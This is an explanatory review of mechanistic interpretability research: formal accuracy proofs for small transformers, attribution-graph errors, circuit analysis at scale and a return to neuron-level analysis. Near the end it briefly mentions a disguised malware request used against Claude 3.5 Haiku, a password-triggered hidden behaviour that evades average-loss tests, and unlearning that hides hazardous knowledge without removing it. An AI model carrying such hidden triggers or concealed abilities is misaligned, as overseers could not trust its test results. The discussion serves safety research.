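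The same strategies work with longer inputs. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, the proof that checks three numbers at a time guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% and ran in under two minutes. Running the model on every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

A proof of this kind guarantees its result for particular groups of inputs, however often they occur. But the 95.3% figure assumes that all sequences are equally likely, and a different source could draw only from the 4.7% that the proof does not cover. Since the proof counts each group separately, one can reweight the groups to compute a new bound, which may be much worse.

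### How small errors add up

The last row of the table shows the main obstacle. The attention scores in these models come from a product of four matrices: the query-side embedding, the query weights, the key weights and the key-side embedding. Gross and colleagues removed one or two main directions from each matrix and tried to put an upper limit on how much the remainder could change the difference between two scores. In the model they studied most closely, neighbouring numbers have scores about 7 apart on the same scale.

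| Method of limiting the remainder | Largest possible change in a score difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Bound each row after multiplying in part, with more main directions removed | 5.67 |
| Multiply the matrices and use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four separate matrices | about 43 |
| Bound each row without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
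| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four separate matrices | 2,732 |

All six figures describe the same remainder. It changes score differences by at most about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring numbers, so the explanation is a good one. But someone who knows only the size of each matrix must allow for all the errors adding up in the same direction. Every entry of the product is a sum over $32^3=32{,}768$ terms. If each term were randomly 1 or −1, the total would typically be about 181, but it could be as large as 32,768.

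Gross and colleagues call this the compounding of structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no shorter explanation of why such errors don't reinforce one another than multiplying everything out. However, their remainder also contained some structure that the explanation had missed. When they replaced its entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest change in a score difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher.

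### Opening the last black box in modular addition

Proofs can also show which part of an accepted explanation is still missing. Nanda and colleagues had described what enters and leaves the MLP in their modular addition model, and Zhong and colleagues had done the same for the Pizza algorithm. Neither group explained how the neurons turn the MLP's inputs into its outputs, except by evaluating them on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this question in Pizza models that add modulo 59 and whose attention to the two numbers is constant and equal. Their analysis leaves out the skip connection around the MLP, which accounted for less than 3% of the variance of the logits in most models.

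Most neurons respond mainly to a single frequency $w$. The input to neuron $i$ is roughly a wave with an angle $\phi_i$, and its effect on candidate answer $c$ is another wave:

$$\text{input}\approx\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\right),\qquad \text{effect on }c\propto\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$$

The output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle, and the angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues noticed that adding up such neurons resembles adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. The area is

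$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This follows from substituting $\theta=\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi$, which turns the second cosine into $\cos(w(c-a-b)+2\theta)$. Its sine part integrates to zero by symmetry, leaving $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ multiplied by the integral of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos2\theta$, which is 2/3. Even a few neurons come close to the exact value. For $a=b=c=0$ and evenly spaced angles, eight neurons give 0.785 and sixteen give 0.693, compared with the exact 0.667.

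The proof relies on the curve's limited slope, which keeps the error of each narrow rectangle small. It treats ReLU as half a linear function and half an absolute value, and bounds only the second half, because the first is easy to describe directly. Adding the limits for all neurons gives a bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, in time proportional to the number of neurons. For the four main frequencies of the model studied most closely, the proved bounds on relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70. The actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the bounds were 11 to 16 times too large. They still show that the integral captures a real part of the computation, since a useless approximation would have a bound of 1 or more.

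The account fits some networks better than others. In 100 of 151 trained models, the main input and output frequencies matched in all neurons. Across those 100 models, 82% of the frequencies had actual errors below 0.1. The median error bound for these frequencies was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method.

The analysis also resolved a puzzle about the two algorithms. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits of these supposed Pizza models, and the Pizza formula explained only 86%. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the absolute-value half of ReLU, the figures were 85% for Clock and 99% for Pizza. The difference comes from a weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice its main frequency. Together the two waves multiply $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ by a factor of the form

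$$\left|\cos u\right|-\varepsilon\cos 2u,\qquad u=\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, the factor falls to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it stays between 0.2 and 0.8. The weaker wave therefore helps the model where the Pizza algorithm fails, and makes its logits look more like those of the Clock algorithm. Choosing between the two mechanisms by fitting formulas to the complete logits would have given the wrong answer for the main part of this MLP.

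### Rival explanations of one network

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to compare competing accounts of how networks with one hidden layer combine two permutations of five objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 input pairs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had argued in 2023 that such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that neurons respond to blocks of permutations called cosets, such as all the permutations that send object 1 to place 3.

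Wu and colleagues found that the two descriptions fit together. In the simplest case, the network assigns a number $f$ to each of the five objects. For inputs $x$ and $y$, with $y$ applied first, it has a neuron for every pair of objects $i$ and $j$, with activation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_{x^{-1}(i)}-f_{y(j)}\big).$$

This neuron is off whenever the combined permutation sends $j$ to $i$. When it is on, it lowers the logits of all answers that send $j$ to $i$, relative to the others. Apart from a constant, the logit of answer $z$ is then

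$$-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_{x^{-1}(z(j))}-f_{y(j)}\big).$$

For the correct answer, all five differences are zero. For any other answer, they still sum to zero but are not all zero (if the five numbers are distinct), so at least one is positive and the logit is lower. The account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional matrix representation much more often than another of the same dimension. A minimal circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

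To turn an explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer in that network. In their account, symmetry makes the lead the same for every input pair, so one run is enough.
3. Use the real weights to limit how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
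4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the third step would reveal a large difference. Across 100 networks, proofs based on the new account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the networks where the proofs failed did not fit the account. In some, neurons that should have shared the same numbers $f$ used different ones, and in others some of the pairs had no neuron. Without these cases the average bound was 91.7%, though Wu and colleagues identified them only after seeing which proofs failed.

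The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. This doesn't refute the account, because a better proof might use the same observations more efficiently. But many different weights fit the account by being constant on the right blocks, and only some of them would solve the task, so a proof has to allow for those that wouldn't. All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues could not explain, also had the properties that both earlier accounts describe.

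Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the account could not hold, and the results still appeared to support it. The interventions therefore could not confirm the account, though they might have exposed a badly wrong one. By contrast, a high bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound may reflect either a poor explanation or a clumsy proof.

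### What proofs cannot yet reach

Each of these studies avoids a large part of an ordinary transformer. Gross and colleagues' models have no MLP, Yip and colleagues' have constant attention, and Wu and colleagues' have no attention. None of the proofs covers normalization or more than one layer. Even when the task was finding the largest number, Gross and colleagues could not make the OV circuit's part of the proof much shorter, because they had no explanation of how the circuit copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions. They also treat the weights as exact real numbers and leave rounding errors to future work.

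A proof requires a precise definition of success and a precise set of inputs. Arithmetic provides both, but no formula gives the correct next word of a conversation. One could instead try to prove that a simplified model stays close to the original, but the errors would compound in the same way, across many more matrices.

Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether the approach can work for larger models, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can produce faithful explanations at that size. They suggest that estimates of the typical error might replace worst-case limits. This would avoid most of the compounding of errors, but would no longer guarantee anything about rare inputs on which the errors add up instead of cancelling.

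## What changes in deeper and larger models

Folding weight matrices is exact in a model of any size. Whether omitting or freezing part of a network is justified depends on what that network has learned, and researchers have mostly tested these simplifications on small networks. The largest model in the experiments on removing LayerNorm is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the proofs about accuracy cover only one-layer models. A simplification that works in a small model is worth trying in a larger one, but it still needs to be tested there.

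### How the number of paths grows

A path to the output can pass through at most one head in each layer. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer therefore has $\binom{L}{k}H^k$ chains of $k$ heads. The number of single heads grows linearly with depth, the number of two-head chains roughly quadratically, and the number of three-head chains roughly cubically.

| Model | Single heads | Chains of two | Chains of three |
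|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 12 heads each | 24 | 144 | 0 |
| Smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, 12 heads each) | 144 | 9,504 | 380,160 |
| GPT-3 (96 layers, 96 heads each) | 9,216 | 42 million | 126 billion |

Elhage and colleagues set aside chains of two attention heads in their small model, but expected them to matter more in larger models. One reason is that a single head is poorly suited to passing on small pieces of information, such as whether a text is in the past tense. It has only one attention pattern and often copies 64 or 128 dimensions, far more than such information needs. Combining heads in chains makes many more attention patterns possible, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

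The ablation method is easier to reuse in deeper models than its result is. It takes one normal run, plus another for each possible chain length, including zero. An attention-only model with 12 layers would need 14 runs and one with 96 layers would need 98, no matter how many chains there are. But ordinary models also have MLPs, and the method doesn't separate the paths that run through them.

Chains also affect where heads attend. In a second-layer head, the query and the key can each draw on the embedding directly or through any of 12 first-layer heads, so the attention score is a sum of $13\times13=169$ terms. In the third layer, the sum has 28,561 terms. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 depends on such chains. Early heads detect the repeated name, later heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, and the name movers use it to avoid attending to that name. An ablation that reuses recorded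 attention patterns doesn't test these chains.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

In replacement models, small errors accumulate with depth. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and let everything else run normally. The resulting model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because they had chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

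The transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features, with 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7%.

Attribution graphs avoid the mismatch on a given prompt by adding the errors back as constants. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the corrected model also responds to changes as the original does. They perturbed both models in the same way, with attention patterns frozen, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with changes of equal size but somewhat different direction, for which the error would be $2(1-0.8)=0.4$.

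The agreement was much worse many layers later. The direction of the changes drifted gradually, but their size could become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen normalization divisors, which can't rescale a change as it grows.

The graphs did better in another test, in which the researchers ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. This test is easier because the graph only has to rank the effects roughly correctly. Ameisen and colleagues also note that, with attention frozen, the graph's direct effects between features are almost certain to match the measured ones, so only the indirect effects are informative. To change the model's output, they often had to set features to negative multiples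 of their original values, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

A graph therefore shows which nearby features matter more reliably than it shows the size of an effect ten layers later. It can also fail completely on unusual prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for malware that the user has disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words are error terms, so the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal.

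### Seven steps merged into one

The norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth. Because each block normalizes what it reads, information from an early layer fades unless later layers write it again. If the norm doubled every ten layers, something written once at layer 5 would have a quarter of its original relative size by layer 25. Models may therefore write the same information in many layers.

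A per-layer transcoder has separate features for each layer, so when similar features repeat across layers, each repetition appears as a separate step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The per-layer graph for this prompt contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to all later layers, so the seven steps collapse into features at layer 1.

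The shorter, merged graph is easier to read, and a single missing feature is less likely to break a path through it. But the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other through the following layers. This alternating chain has much the same effect as a feedback loop, although information can't flow backwards within a single run. The merged graph hides the chain. If the loop is real, suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers should weaken the Copenhagen features in later ones, which the merged graph would not predict. Because the evidence for the loop comes from another replacement model, this test would have to be run on the original model.

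### The same checks on image models

*DifFRACT* repeated the ablation test on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model that keeps separate streams for the image and the prompt and exchanges information between them through attention. In each of 86 graphs, the researchers ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model and measured the effect on the other features. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.68 for graphs explaining image features and 0.55 for those explaining text features. These correlations are respectable next to the language model's 0.72, particularly since the image model's attention patterns could change in response to the ablations.

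The researchers also trained transcoders for two other image models. For each model, the table shows how closely the final output matched the original after transcoders replaced 32 of its MLPs, and how well the graphs for image features predicted the effects of ablations.

| Model | Similarity of final outputs (cosine) | Rank correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 0.78 | 0.68 |
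| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium | 0.92 | 0.58 |

Ranking the three models by their transcoders' outputs gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how well their graphs predicted interventions. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the graphs covered different sets of features and noise levels. Still, someone who judged the transcoders by their outputs alone would have trusted the SD3.5-medium graphs most, although those graphs predicted interventions worst.

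Even the graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell] are far from complete. For image features, earlier features in the graph supply an average of 46% of the input the graph is meant to explain, and error terms supply 30%. For text features, earlier features supply 84%.

### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

Some methods work in much larger language models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Direct logit attribution, attention pattern analysis and activation patching all worked without major changes and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that determine the output.

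In Chinchilla, finding the important components scaled better than explaining what they compute. Some of the attention heads attend to the correct letter, and the researchers could greatly compress these heads' queries, keys and values without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as second or third. But when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random labels, this explanation covered only part of what the heads do. Friedman and colleagues later found the same weakness in tiny models.

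### Leaving out whole layers

Removing a layer deletes every path that runs through it. In the smallest GPT-2, a signal can pass through any of a layer's 12 heads or go around them, so removing one layer's attention deletes 12 of every 13 paths through the heads. If all paths mattered equally, the model could hardly keep working after losing so many.

Large models can lose many layers and still score well on some benchmarks. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of neighbouring layers from open models and then briefly fine-tuned what was left. In some models, they could remove up to half of the layers before scores on common question-answering tests fell much. The number of paths in a model therefore greatly overstates how much one has to explain to account for its score on such a test. But the fine-tuning may have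 trained the remaining layers to do some of what the removed layers did, so the result doesn't show that the original model doesn't use its deeper layers.

Whether a layer seems dispensable also depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most layers seem dispensable when researchers only compare the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers. When the model has to write its own answer, the middle and deep layers become essential for reasoning and for keeping a long text coherent.

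One likely reason is that small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and removing some layers lowers the probability of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%. The loss per step rises by only 0.009 nats, but the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly falls from 90% to 37%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test that depends on a single step would barely change.

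### Why a small average loss can hide a rare ability

If an ability helps on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and losing it raises the loss by $s$ nats on each of them, the average loss rises by $fs$. Losing an ability that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 raises the average by only 0.0005 nats. A simplification that raises the average loss by 0.01 nats could therefore remove 20 such abilities at once.

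This problem probably gets worse with scale. Small models already learn the most common patterns in text, so much of what a larger model adds must be useful only occasionally. A tolerance for added loss that was harmless in a small model may then allow a simplification to remove many of the abilities that make the larger one worth studying. Converting the added loss into equivalent training compute makes the total damage easier to grasp but doesn't identify the missing abilities.

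In the extreme case, $f$ is zero. If a model behaves differently after a secret password that never occurs in the test text, a simplification can delete this behaviour without changing the average. The only remedy is to test the simplified model on prompts that call for the ability, and such prompts are hard to write for unknown abilities.

### Training models with few connections

One way to avoid dropping so much from a model is to train it with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task. The remaining circuit was often small enough to follow by hand, with neurons that corresponded to natural concepts.

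Sparser weights made the models less capable, but larger models offered a better balance between capability and interpretability. The researchers had not yet found a way to keep the circuits easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Chinchilla has more than a thousand times as many parameters. Circuits in sparse models also still need to be checked, because later evidence shows that they can be unfaithful.

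### Reading neurons directly

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders add reconstruction errors that the original model doesn't have. In late 2026, several researchers argued for returning to the model's own neurons, which need no reconstruction.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. In the early image model InceptionV1, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, at least 99% were. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

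The most direct evidence in a large language model comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each token raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. Using such descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

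The 2.9% needs the same caution as any average. If the original loss were 2 nats, it would be a rise of 0.058 nats, enough to cover the loss of more than a hundred of the rare abilities in the earlier example. The paper's section on restoring reasoning after removing weak activations suggests that reasoning suffered more than the average indicates. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire by pointing out that Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Results on typical text are not enough for that purpose.

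Larger models can need a smaller share of their neurons at each token and still leave a researcher far more neurons to study. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

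Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons in each layer at each token, or thousands per token in a model with a few dozen layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only 235 features per token across all layers, but with an error of 21.7%. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons whose weak activations they had set to zero, and the transcoders did better on every measure of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. Researchers must partly choose between a short description with unexplained errors and a much longer one that uses the model's own neurons.

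A neuron's effect may be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and promotes "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

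They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This helps justify multiplying weights across distant layers, because an early neuron's output probably means much the same thing in a later layer as in a nearby one. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so ablating one neuron at a time would make most of them look dispensable, as with backup heads.

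Anthropic now gives less priority to fully decomposing its models. Its interpretability team concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Another is the need to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

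Neurons can be useful for such work even without a complete account of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of these training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a low test score was poor evidence that the ability was gone.
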